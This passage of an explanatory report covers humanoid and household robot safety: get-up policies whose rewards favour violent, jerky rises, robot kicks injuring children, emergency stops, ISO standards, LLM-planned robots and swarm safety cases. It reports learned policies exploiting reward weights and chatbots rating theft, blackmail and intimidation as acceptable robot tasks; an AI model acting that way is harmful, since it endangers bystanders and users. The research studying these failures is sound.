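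Chen's explanation also assumes that the robot had a learned recovery policy. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that the G1 then came with a hand-designed getting-up routine, which took about 11 seconds and worked only when the robot lay on its back on flat ground. Unitree may have replaced that routine in the following year. The robot's logs would show which software was running, but nobody has published them.

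### How a humanoid learns to get up

Robots that cannot get up need people to rescue them. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American competition for disaster-response robots, 26 of 46 trials included a fall, and people had to step in after 25 of those. Engineers struggle to write a recovery routine for every position a robot can land in. Many now train a policy in simulation to get the robot up instead.

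Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, trained one for the G1 with 4,096 simulated robots at once. The policy sends a command to each of the robot's 23 joints 50 times a second. Its published reward has more than two dozen terms, but the main trade-off is

reward = 2.5·(height + upright) − 0.1·(effort + jerkiness)

The height term is 1 when the head is at least a metre above the floor and falls to 0.1 when the head is on the floor. The upright term is 1 when the trunk is vertical and about 0.05 when it is horizontal. Two of the penalties are

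effort = 0.0000025 × the sum of (torque)² over all joints

jerkiness = 0.01 × the sum of (change in command since the last step)² over all joints

Torque is in newton-metres, and each command lies between −1 and 1.

These weights favour a fast, violent rise. Suppose one robot stands up in one second and another in six, and each collects the reward for lying down, about 0.4 a step, until it is standing and collects 5. Over a training episode of 500 steps, or ten seconds, they earn

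fast: 50 × 0.4 + 450 × 5 = 2,270

slow: 300 × 0.4 + 200 × 5 = 1,120

If the fast robot drove every joint at 80 newton-metres, about the limit of its leg motors, and flipped every command from one extreme to the other at each step, the effort penalty would be 0.37 and the jerkiness penalty 0.92. Multiplied by 0.1, the two penalties together would subtract about 0.13 points per step, or 6 points over the whole second, from the robot's lead of 1,150.

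This sum leaves out other penalties, and Huang and colleagues rescale each group of terms during training, which gives the penalties more influence. But their experiments had the same result when they used reward functions alone. The simulated robots tended to learn "violent and jerky motions", hitting the ground hard and bouncing. The researchers therefore also limited the size of the commands and tightened the limit as training went on. On flat ground, their measure of jerkiness was 2.90 with the limit and 9.52 without it. The resulting policy got a real G1 to its feet in all 20 trials.

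He and colleagues had the same problem. With weak penalties, their simulated robot learned to stand up in less than a second, which they considered unsafe for a real one. They slowed the motion down eightfold and trained another policy to copy it under much stronger penalties. For comparison, they tested a method that other researchers had designed for animated characters. It got the simulated robot up from its back 93 percent of the time, close to the 95 percent their own method achieved, but its commands were nearly ten times as jittery and the robot kept jumping after it had stood up.

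### A simulator with no people in it

Huang and colleagues' simulator contains flat ground, platforms, walls and slopes, but no people. In the simulator, swinging a leg through empty air takes a little effort. In real life, the same swing can break the nose of a man kneeling in its path, but nothing in training taught the policy to avoid the swing when a person is in the way.

Training a robot to withstand disturbances may add to the danger. Researchers showed that their policies could cope with a 3 kg ball, blows from a stick and thrown objects. A policy that senses only the robot's joints and orientation responds to a man's grip as another force to overcome. That could explain why grabbing the G1 did not settle its movements, although nobody has tested this.

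Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, trained a G1 to get up from beneath obstacles by rewarding it for reducing the overlap between its body and the obstacle. In one test, it tipped a rigid equipment case aside and stood up. This ability is useful after a warehouse accident, but the robot again sensed only its own body, so it had no direct way to tell an equipment case from a person bending over the robot.

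If Chen is right, the harm came from an interaction between a policy that did what its reward favoured and a person who was not accounted for in its training. That would make it a systemic failure, but a foreseeable one, because both research teams had described violent recoveries a year earlier and people naturally reach for a falling robot.

### What a penalty for contact or speed would cost

A penalty for hitting people would have no effect unless engineers also put people in the simulator. The penalty would also have to exclude contact with the floor, because the robot pushes itself up with its hands and knees. Huang and colleagues already use a related penalty for feet that push sideways against something, but set its weight to zero on flat ground.

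Even if it trained with simulated bystanders, a robot without cameras could not learn to avoid a particular person. At best it would learn to keep its limbs close to its body and to yield when it touched something unexpected. A robot with cameras could wait until people had moved away, but engineers would need to realistically simulate people who grab it, kneel beside it or run up to it.

Training a robot with a speed penalty doesn't require simulating people. The energy of a moving limb rises with the square of its speed, so if a foot and shin weigh 3 kg, slowing them from 6 metres per second to 2 reduces the energy from 54 joules to 6. But with such a penalty, the robot may never learn to stand up. Training failed when He and colleagues applied all their penalties from the start. Slowing the motion tenfold instead of eightfold also failed, while slowing it fourfold left large torques and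 high joint speeds.

A strict speed limit would also stop a standing robot from taking the quick step that prevents a fall, so engineers would need to apply it only after the robot has fallen.

A simpler safeguard is for the robot to go limp after a fall and stay down until someone has cleared the area and told it to get up. A similar rule would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the woman underneath it after the San Francisco crash. The robot could then no longer get up on its own, which is the aim of this research, and one working alone could lie in a doorway for hours. These drawbacks would matter little at a show with an operator a few steps away.

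### Kicks during martial arts shows

On 1 June 2026 a humanoid, probably also a G1, kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. The robot was performing martial arts moves near children without clear barriers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, and the boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. The database lists remote operation among the systems that may have been involved, while *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes a pre-programmed routine. The exact cause is not known.

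In both accounts, people had told the robot to perform kicks, and a child was within reach. The failure to separate the robot from the audience explains the incident without any emergent behaviour, and a better reward for getting up would not have prevented it.

The distance the organisers needed is easy to estimate. A child walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second would cover 2.25 metres if a supervisor took one second to react and the robot took another half second to stop. If the robot's kick reaches one metre, the audience should stand at least 3.25 metres away, and further if the routine moves the robot around.

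In a later, more serious case, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, and she lost four teeth. Her family reached a settlement with the museum's operator, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026).

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid developer Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that it fired him in September, days after he made his most direct safety complaints, according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). He says he warned executives that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". He also says a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving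 a deep gash in the steel door.

Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports the fired worker's claim that the company rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. His lawyers also allege that Figure "gutted" a safety plan after showing it to investors. A spokesperson replied that the company had fired him for poor performance, called his claims "falsehoods" and said Figure would fight them in court, according to the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

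No ruling on the claims appears to have been reported. Even if Gruendel is right that the robot punched the refrigerator, nobody has publicly explained why it did, so the incident is not evidence of emergent behaviour. Engineers could check his separate claim about the robot's strength by measuring the force and speed of its arm.

### Why an emergency stop can make things worse

A standing humanoid needs its motors to balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall on someone nearby. An industrial arm stays in place because it is bolted to the floor and brakes hold its joints.

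The force of the fall depends on the robot's height and weight. The G1 that Huang and colleagues used was 1.32 metres tall and weighed 35 kg. If it toppled like a rigid, uniform rod of length *L* and mass *m*, its centre would drop by *L*/2. With *g* for gravity and *ω* for the speed of rotation, the energy balance is

*m*·*g*·*L* ÷ 2 = ½·(*m*·*L*² ÷ 3)·*ω*²

The top of the robot moves at *ω*·*L*, so it reaches the floor at

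√(3·*g*·*L*) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.32) ≈ 6.2 metres per second

If the robot toppled like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at about 22 km/h, and the fall would release roughly 230 joules. A limp robot would fold at the knees and hips, so its head would usually land more slowly. But a person standing next to it would have little time to move, because a rod that starts out leaning five degrees hits the floor in about 1.1 seconds.

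Robots can learn to fall more gently. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared methods for controlling the G1 robot as it falls. Leaving the joints without torque led to the hardest landings, with peak forces above 400 newtons. *SafeFall* (2025) uses software that predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and then switches control to a policy trained to limit the damage.

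*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals mostly with damage to the robot. It points out that any broken part puts a commercial robot out of service and costs money. A softer landing may also help someone underneath, but a robot that throws out an arm to protect its hips could hit a bystander.

A better emergency stop would have the robot kneel or sit before it cuts the power. But kneeling requires working software, and a software fault may be why someone pressed the button. In the H1 test, only a complete power shutdown ended the violent movements.

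A controlled descent is therefore safer when the robot is standing and still under control, but cutting the power is safer when it is already thrashing on the ground, because it has no further to fall. The man with the bleeding nose might have avoided the blow if someone had cut the power as soon as the robot landed. Neither option is good in the middle of a kick, because the robot is on one leg and close to the person it might hit.

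### Safety standards for robots that have to balance

Factories have long kept people safe from robot arms with fences and gates that stop the arm when someone opens them. Other arms work beside people at limited force and speed, so that a collision does not injure anyone. In a newer approach, the arm senses people nearby and slows down. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm, which can move at up to 10 metres per second, had been certified to ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The company says it is the first fenceless, high-speed arm to be certified to that standard.

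A fence would work as well for a humanoid, and would have protected both children. The other two methods are harder to apply. A 35 kg robot standing on one leg has to push down with about 340 newtons just to support its weight, so engineers cannot limit the force in its legs as they would in a light robot arm. It also cannot always slow down when someone approaches, because it may need to step quickly to stay upright. Engineers could still limit the force in its arms whenever the robot is not using them to get up.

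The older standards do not fully cover humanoid robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots that move around, and ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that have to balance actively. ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial settings.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap in industry. It applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the industry could not agree on what counts as a humanoid, so the group based the standard on a hazard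 the robots share, falling over without power.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and by February 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. Franklin expected publication in about May 2028. A second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs.

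The standard would not have applied to any of the shows. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. ISO refers makers of robots for other settings to standards such as ISO 13482. Starting with factories is reasonable, because employers can train workers and control who comes near, but the known injuries to children happened at public entertainment events.

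Research has not filled the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, including collision avoidance and falls, and fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or social effects. It also found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

These incidents don't show how often humanoids hurt people. China alone made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. A few known injuries among so many robots could mean that the risk is low, but most of the robots may seldom come near the public, and the known cases often came to light because someone was filming. To calculate an injury rate, researchers would need the number of hours robots spend within reach of people and reports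 of the injuries that nobody filmed.

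## Robots directed by language models

The humanoids at those shows performed set routines, but a robot that helps in a home has to act on requests such as "clear the table", which leave out most of the details. Developers now often use large language models for this, the same kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from vast amounts of text and, more recently, images and video.

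A language model can act as a planner that breaks a request into steps and calls a ready-made skill, such as "pick up the plate", for each step. A vision-language-action model instead turns camera images and the words of the request directly into movement. Developers build this kind of model by further training an image-and-text model on recordings of robot movements, as *AnyCamVLA* (2026) describes.

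Some robots combine a planner with a vision-language-action model. In Google DeepMind's July 2026 system, the planner monitors the task and passes each step to the vision-language-action model (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists other options, in which a language model writes a control program, trains a movement policy, or chooses the forces itself at every step. When Anthropic tested the last option, it paused the simulator while the model worked out each action, because many runs would otherwise have failed just from the model's slowness.

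### Clearing a table while someone is eating

Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, explain an early planning method called SayCan. It gives each available skill a score and picks the highest:

score = *P*(the skill helps with the request) × *P*(the robot can carry it out)

The language model supplies the first probability. Suppose someone asks a robot to clear a table while one person is still eating.

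| Skill | Helps | Can do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the plate | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Take the empty glass | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Ask whether the person has finished | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The robot takes the plate from a person who is still eating, because plates are the obvious thing to clear and this one is easy to grip. If the perception software had added "one person is still eating" to its description of the scene, the language model might have lowered the first probability for taking the plate to 0.10 and raised the one for asking a question to 0.50, and the robot would have asked. Each part could still pass its own tests, because the perception software listed the objects correctly, the planner chose a plausible step and the skill gripped the plate.

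A vision-language-action model does not choose actions by scoring a list of skills. If its training recordings only showed plates on tables where nobody was sitting, an image of a diner's hand on the rim of a plate is unlike anything it was trained on. The robot might grip the plate beside the diner's fingers, pull on it while the diner is holding it, or stop with its arm across the table. The model may also have learned a shortcut. If every recording that contained a plate ended with the robot lifting it, the robot might lift the plate even when someone had asked for the salt.

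When a planner passes steps to a movement model, the robot can fail to follow a restriction included in a step. For example, the planner may produce the step "take the empty plates without disturbing the person eating", but the movement model may have learned to respond only to "take" and "plates".

### Harmful tasks that resemble tidying

Hundt and colleagues tested whether language models would approve tasks that a robot should refuse. In the 2024 version of their paper, they tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms, and asked it to rate the difficulty of 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and intimidation. They then repeated the test and also asked whether each task was acceptable.

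| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft CoPilot | 1 | 4 |
| Google Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |

The only harmful task that none of the four chatbots rejected was moving a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, out of reach without permission. In a home, this could easily happen by accident. A robot clearing a dining room may move a walking frame from beside a chair to the corner as part of ordinary tidying, leaving its owner stuck at the table. Whether this is harmful depends on who needs the frame and whether they agreed to the move, and the robot cannot tell either from looking at the frame.

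The researchers also tested for discrimination by adding descriptions of people to the prompts. GPT-3.5 gave blind and paralysed people low trust as partners in a manufacturing task. When it had to choose whom to ask to cook dinner, it strongly favoured people without disabilities over people with any disability. Another model, Mistral 7B, tended to assign such chores to people from less powerful groups instead. A robot would not necessarily receive these descriptions, but the researchers wanted to find out what would happen if developers let its decisions depend on them, as some published designs do.

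The "acceptable" column is stronger evidence than the feasibility ratings, because a chatbot that rates a theft as feasible may be right. Hundt and colleagues nevertheless count such a rating as a form of approval. They also call a model unsafe after a single failure, by analogy with test flights, so their finding that every model failed gives little indication of how often a robot would do harm. They ran each prompt once, without operating a robot.

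Asking about acceptability reduced the share of wrong decisions from roughly a fifth to an eighth, so some of the failures came from how the researchers asked the question. A developer could have the planner check whether each step is acceptable before taking it, though this would add some delay.

King's College London's summary of the research, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), describes popular models as unsafe for general-purpose robots and calls for independent certification, as in aviation or medicine. Models much better than those of December 2023 were already available by 2025 and would probably approve fewer of the 31 tasks, but no repeat of the test on 2026 models seems to have appeared.

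### Tests of physical common sense

A robot can also hurt someone while carrying out a harmless request, for example by handing a child hot coffee. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise such dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced it, and Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, expanded it into ASIMOV-2.0.

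The new version has three parts. The researchers based 319 written scenarios on reports from American emergency departments, such as one in which a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. They also generated 287 short videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous, and 164 images that each come with a limit on what the robot can do. For example, the robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms for 10 to 20 kg, and cannot lift anything heavier. The model has to point to the objects the robot can safely lift. People supplied the reference answers.

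The leading models of September 2025 did well on the written scenarios. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3 percent of cases on average. The top models were worse at judging the effects of actions, scoring 74 percent on how an action would change the risk and 66 percent on how severe an injury was likely to be afterwards. On video, accuracy in recognising risks fell by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40 for GPT-5.

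On the images, models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. A single wrong point counts as a violation however many others are right, but a model that never pointed at anything would score perfectly. Models did better when they had more time to reason, and Jindal and colleagues reduced violations further with special training. But a robot near people cannot always wait, and the smaller, faster models that could run on board generally scored lower.

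Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's latest planner was better than its predecessor and rival models at following physical limits and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. Identifying how far a task has progressed remains difficult. The planner put video frames into the correct one of five progress bands 57.4 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for guessing.

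Google DeepMind introduced the benchmark's successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same time. It tests whether a planner refuses to command an unsafe movement, recognises an impossible task and asks for human help when uncertain. These tasks are closer to a robot's work than answering questions about pictures. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, objects that the benchmark evaluates a model and does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. For instance, a planner might have information that its arm can lift a 9 kg pot, but not that the kitchen floor is slippery.

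Google DeepMind, the developer, seems to agree that the results do not yet justify relying on the planner for safety. In the model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use the model in healthcare, transport or other work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

### Fetching butter with a real robot

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a real robot at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. They chose a small wheeled robot with a camera and a lidar sensor because it was simple enough to need no vision-language-action model, so any planning failure would be the language model's. The language models could drive and turn the robot, take photographs, look at a map and exchange messages with people.

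The full job was to collect butter from the kitchen, bring it to someone and return to the charger. The researchers also tested five parts of the job separately. Six models attempted each task five times, and three people did the same tasks by remote control with the same tools.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 63% | 100% |
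| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole job | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, scoring 40 percent, against 95 percent for people. A version of Gemini that Google trained specially for robotics scored 27 percent. With only five attempts per task, the scores on individual tasks are rough. Two successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 5 and 85 percent. But the overall gap between the models and people is too large to be due to chance, and people achieved their score using an interface designed for language models.

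The models' mistakes with people resemble the table example. xAI's model Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived and returned the robot to its charger six seconds later. Both steps were correct, but nobody had had time to take the butter.

More seriously, the researchers found that a model would send the robot down a flight of stairs because it had no information that the robot had wheels. Once they added this to its instructions, it began to avoid stairs. Later, while trying to warn people about some stairs, a model moved the robot closer to photograph them, but controlled its movements so poorly that the robot drove off the edge.

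This is a modest example of emergent behaviour. Warning people about stairs is sensible, and slightly inaccurate driving does no harm in the middle of a room, but together they led to the fall. As with Uber's brake suppression and Cruise's pullover, a measure meant to protect people created the danger, but here no engineer had written the measure.

The scores come from October 2025, and newer models would probably do better, but speed is still a problem. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) cites a test in which leading models using a real robot arm took about 30 minutes to do tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds. According to the survey, there is no known benchmark that measures whether real robots do what real users want over repeated sessions. *LEASH* (2026) finds that the safety of such robots has received much less attention than their abilities.

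### When the camera moves

Butter-Bench left out vision-language-action models, which have weaknesses of their own. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a new policy called w²VLA on a standard set of simulated tasks, then changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the camera's position or the wording of the request. The policy succeeded about 88.6 percent of the time on the unchanged tasks.

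| Change | Success rate | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 88.1% | 0.5 |
| Background | 87.5% | 1.1 |
| Lighting | 87.0% | 1.6 |
| Layout of the objects | 67.3% | 21.3 |
| Camera position | 9.8% | 78.8 |

The policy handled reworded requests because a planner first translates each request into standard steps, so the part that controls movement never receives the original words. "Clear the table" and "tidy up after dinner" could both become "pick up the plate". Rewording can still lead the planner to choose the wrong steps, which the rest of the system will then carry out competently. Policies without this translation can be more sensitive to wording. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), replacing "pick" with words such as "grab" or "retrieve" made both policies in the comparison perform worse.

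The camera result is not peculiar to w²VLA. *AnyCamVLA* cites tests in which moving the camera cut other policies' success from over 90 percent to below 30. These policies learn from flat images without information about where the camera is, so they tend to learn movements that work only from the viewpoints in their training. If someone dusting a shelf turns a camera by five degrees, an object a metre away appears to shift by about

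100 × tan 5° ≈ 9 centimetres

That is roughly the width of a mug, so a policy that has learned to reach for a fixed spot in the image would close its gripper beside the mug, where the diner's hand may be.

A failed task is not necessarily dangerous, since in most misses the robot hits nothing. These tests record whether the robot finished the task, not what it hit, so their results can't be converted into an injury rate. They matter for safety because they show that a harmless-looking change, which no household would think to report, can invalidate a good test result.

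Researchers have had some success with repairs. *PerturBot* (2026) trained a policy on deliberately altered data and raised its success rate from 42 to 64 percent, with a margin of error of 13 or 14 points on each figure. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) trained a policy with five camera positions and showed that it worked on a real robot even while someone held the camera. The policy still failed when the target was at the edge of the picture or the arm blocked the view, which is likely to be common at a crowded table.

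### From a sensible answer to a safe movement

A good language model will answer no when asked whether a robot should reach across someone who is eating, but the question already describes the hazard. In a dining room, the robot has to notice the person and connect them with the movement it is about to make, and do so in time. The lower scores for video than for text in ASIMOV-2.0 suggest how much performance drops when a model must first notice the hazard.

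A language model can judge a situation correctly and still misjudge when the robot must act. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot hand moving at half a metre per second covers nearly 40 centimetres in that time. A robot that acts on a late estimate cannot prevent the injury, which is worse than the needless stop an early estimate causes.

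The movement also has to match the decision. Suppose a robot notices the diner's hand 95 percent of the time, then chooses a safe action 95 percent of the time, and then carries it out correctly 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three go right in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86 percent

of cases, although each part looks reliable when tested alone.

People can inspect a plan before the robot acts on it. If the planner's next step is "take the plate from the person eating", a supervisor or a separate program can reject it. A vision-language-action model produces numbers instead. A robot with two arms, each with seven joints and a gripper, needs 16 numbers per command, or 800 numbers a second at 50 commands a second. Engineers can use these numbers to reconstruct where the arm went, but not whether the policy slowed down because of the diner's hand or a shadow on the tablecloth.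 A readable plan doesn't solve this, because a step such as "take the glass" doesn't specify the speed, force or path.

Engineers don't need to understand the policy to apply the same limits on speed, force and distance from people that they use for factory arms. Stopping can still be dangerous, as when an arm is holding hot soup above someone's lap, and this shares some of the problems of a humanoid's emergency stop. The limits protect people from hard blows but can't prevent mistakes about what an instruction or situation means, such as slowly and gently putting a cup of scalding tea in front of a toddler.

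### The case for general knowledge

Behaviour that nobody specified can also be useful, because robots that follow fixed rules fail too, often in ways that a language model might avoid. A programmer is unlikely to write a rule about a child with his grandmother's pill in his mouth, but the best models recognised most dangers of this kind from a written description. In Butter-Bench, GPT-5 picked out the bag with the butter because a sticker on it mentioned chilling perishables, although nobody had programmed the robot to look for that sticker.

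General knowledge could help to close the semantic gap that Burton and McDermid describe between what people intend and what engineers write down. Someone who asks a robot to clear a table does not want it to take food from a diner who is still eating, and a language model can infer this from the many descriptions of meals in its training data. It can also use rules written in ordinary language. In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* found that written rules, which it calls constitutions, improved models' safety judgements, and that software could improve those judgements further by amending the rules automatically.

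In *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind promises a robot that handles tasks it has not been trained on and adapts to unfamiliar situations. In its documentation, however, the company describes the family's on-board movement model as limited in its ability to handle tasks unlike those in its training (Google DeepMind, 2026). Both can be true if the planner's knowledge is broad but the movement model's is narrow. For example, such a robot might plan correctly how to use an unfamiliar pan but be unable to pick it up safely.

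The most promising arrangement lets the language model direct the robot only within limits it cannot change. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together likely to stop an accident. This works best if the safeguards have different weaknesses. If the language model also detects people and triggers the stop, one misread image can both send the arm towards a diner and keep it moving. A simple proximity sensor would not make the same mistake, because it does not interpret the scene.

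## A safety argument for a robot swarm in a public cloakroom

Limits on speed and force can make a single robot safer, but they do little about what a group of robots does together. Robots that each drive slowly and hit nobody can still block a fire exit together. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to assure this kind of collective behaviour before a swarm goes into service. Its example is a swarm that runs the cloakroom at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests, collecting, storing and returning their jackets.

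The process produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and air traffic control already rely on safety cases. The method is hard to apply to a swarm because nobody writes down its collective behaviour, and existing robot standards cover only individual robots.

### The robots' rules

Each robot acts on what its own cameras and laser sensors detect and on short-range messages from its neighbours, with no central computer directing it. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a small version in which five robots fetch three carriers, the platforms that hold the jackets. A robot wanders at random until it finds a carrier, drives underneath, lifts it, and wanders again until it reaches the delivery area. It turns away when it detects a wall or another robot.

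Each rule governs only one robot's behaviour, but together the robots deliver the carriers without a plan or a coordinator. The same rules can also cause several robots to gather in front of a fire exit, or to spend so much time avoiding one another that they deliver few jackets.

### From hazards to trials in six stages

AERoS adapts AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS as six stages that run alongside the development of a learned component, such as a stop-sign detector. AERoS keeps the six stages but treats emergence, rather than learning, as the source of difficulty.

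Engineers begin by listing hazards of the whole swarm, such as a blocked escape route, and describing the room, the robots and the behaviour they want. In the second stage they turn the hazards into requirements with numbers. These are some of the requirements for the cloakroom:

| Concern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hard collisions | Fewer than one a day above 0.5 metres per second when nothing is faulty |
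| Lost communication | Less than 0.1% more hard collisions when 10% of the robots cannot communicate |
| Idle robots | Fewer than 10% stationary for over 10 seconds outside the delivery area |
| Speed near guests | Below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest |
| Close approaches | Fewer than 10 within 2 metres of a person, for the whole swarm, in 1,000 seconds |
| Calls for help | Fewer than five robots asking a trained worker for help at once |

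A safety engineer reviewed the list. The researchers checked all but one of the requirements in a 3D simulation of a four-metre-square laboratory, but published no pass rates. The unchecked requirement was that the robots operate only where people carry devices that report their location to the robots. A guest could easily leave such a device in the pocket of the jacket they hand in.

Some of the example thresholds conflict with the job of returning jackets. A limit of nine close approaches in 1,000 seconds allows about 32 an hour. If each returned jacket requires a close approach, 50 guests would wait up to an hour and a half, and 10,000 guests nearly 13 days. Either the robots would have to leave the jackets at a counter, away from people, or the engineers would have to relax the threshold and justify the new one.

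In the third stage, engineers decide what information the robots may use and how to test them. The cloakroom simulations have to include sloping floors and communication failures, for example, and a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery area. In the fourth stage, engineers work on the individual robots' rules, by hand or with software that evolves them, until the group performs well.

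Engineers then verify the swarm against each safety requirement, using a method that suits it. They can test a swarm with broken wheel motors physically or in simulation, because a faulty wheel is hard to model mathematically. They can use a mathematical model to study how long robots stand still. In the last stage, they install the rules on real robots, record how reality may differ from the tests, and try the swarm in a controlled area with a way to shut down every robot.

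The researchers call this last stage deployment, but it ends with those trials. AERoS has no stage for collecting evidence once the swarm is working at real events.

York's guidance for whole machines, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), also covers only work done before a machine enters service. It divides its top-level claim, that the machine is sufficiently safe throughout its life, into safety within the conditions the machine was designed for and safety outside them. In the cloakroom, engineers would use SACE to decide what a robot should do after someone spills a drink on the floor, and AMLAS to argue that its camera software recognises a carrier. SACE does not explicitly address the extra risks of several machines working together, which AERoS tries to cover.

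### The fire-exit claim

An AMLAS argument consists of a claim, the context in which it holds, the assumptions behind it, a strategy for supporting it, and evidence. Engineers usually draw these as linked boxes. The fire-exit requirement from the 2024 tests fits the same form:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No robot ever enters the zone in front of the fire exit. |
| Context | Five robots and three carriers share a room 3.7 metres square for 200 seconds. The zone measures 85 by 185 centimetres. |
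| Assumption | The hazard analysis was right that keeping robots out of this zone keeps the exit usable. |
| Argument | A simple simulation, a detailed simulation and real robots have different weaknesses, so the claim is credible if all three support it. |
| Evidence | 1,000 runs of the simple simulation, 10 of the detailed one and 5 with real robots, plus a mathematical model built from the simulations. |

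The evidence refutes the claim. Robots entered the zone in both simulations and in the real room. The researchers had also surrounded the zone with a 50-centimetre buffer that only one robot at a time was supposed to enter.

| Average time in a 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the exit zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| One robot in the buffer | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |
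| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |

Abeywickrama and colleagues chose these requirements to cover emergent behaviour that nobody could predict from the robots' controllers alone. But this failure was predictable. The robots had no information about the exit, since the tape on the floor was only for human observers. The zone takes up about 11.5 percent of the room. If five robots wander evenly over the floor, the chance that at least one is in the zone at a given moment is

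1 − (1 − 0.115)⁵ ≈ 46 percent

or about 91 seconds in 200. The robots start along one wall and take time to spread out, so the true figure should be somewhat lower, as it was.

A better example of emergence comes from the simple simulation, where the robots spent more time avoiding things than searching, lifting and delivering. A swarm in that state can keep moving without getting anything done. The gap between simulation and reality also matters more for emergence than the failure itself. The detailed simulation ran the same code as the real robots, but it underestimated the time with several robots in the buffer by a factor of four, and the time with a robot in the exit zone by a factor of 1.6. The worst error was in the measure that depends most on robots interacting, although chance may explain part of the difference, with so few runs.

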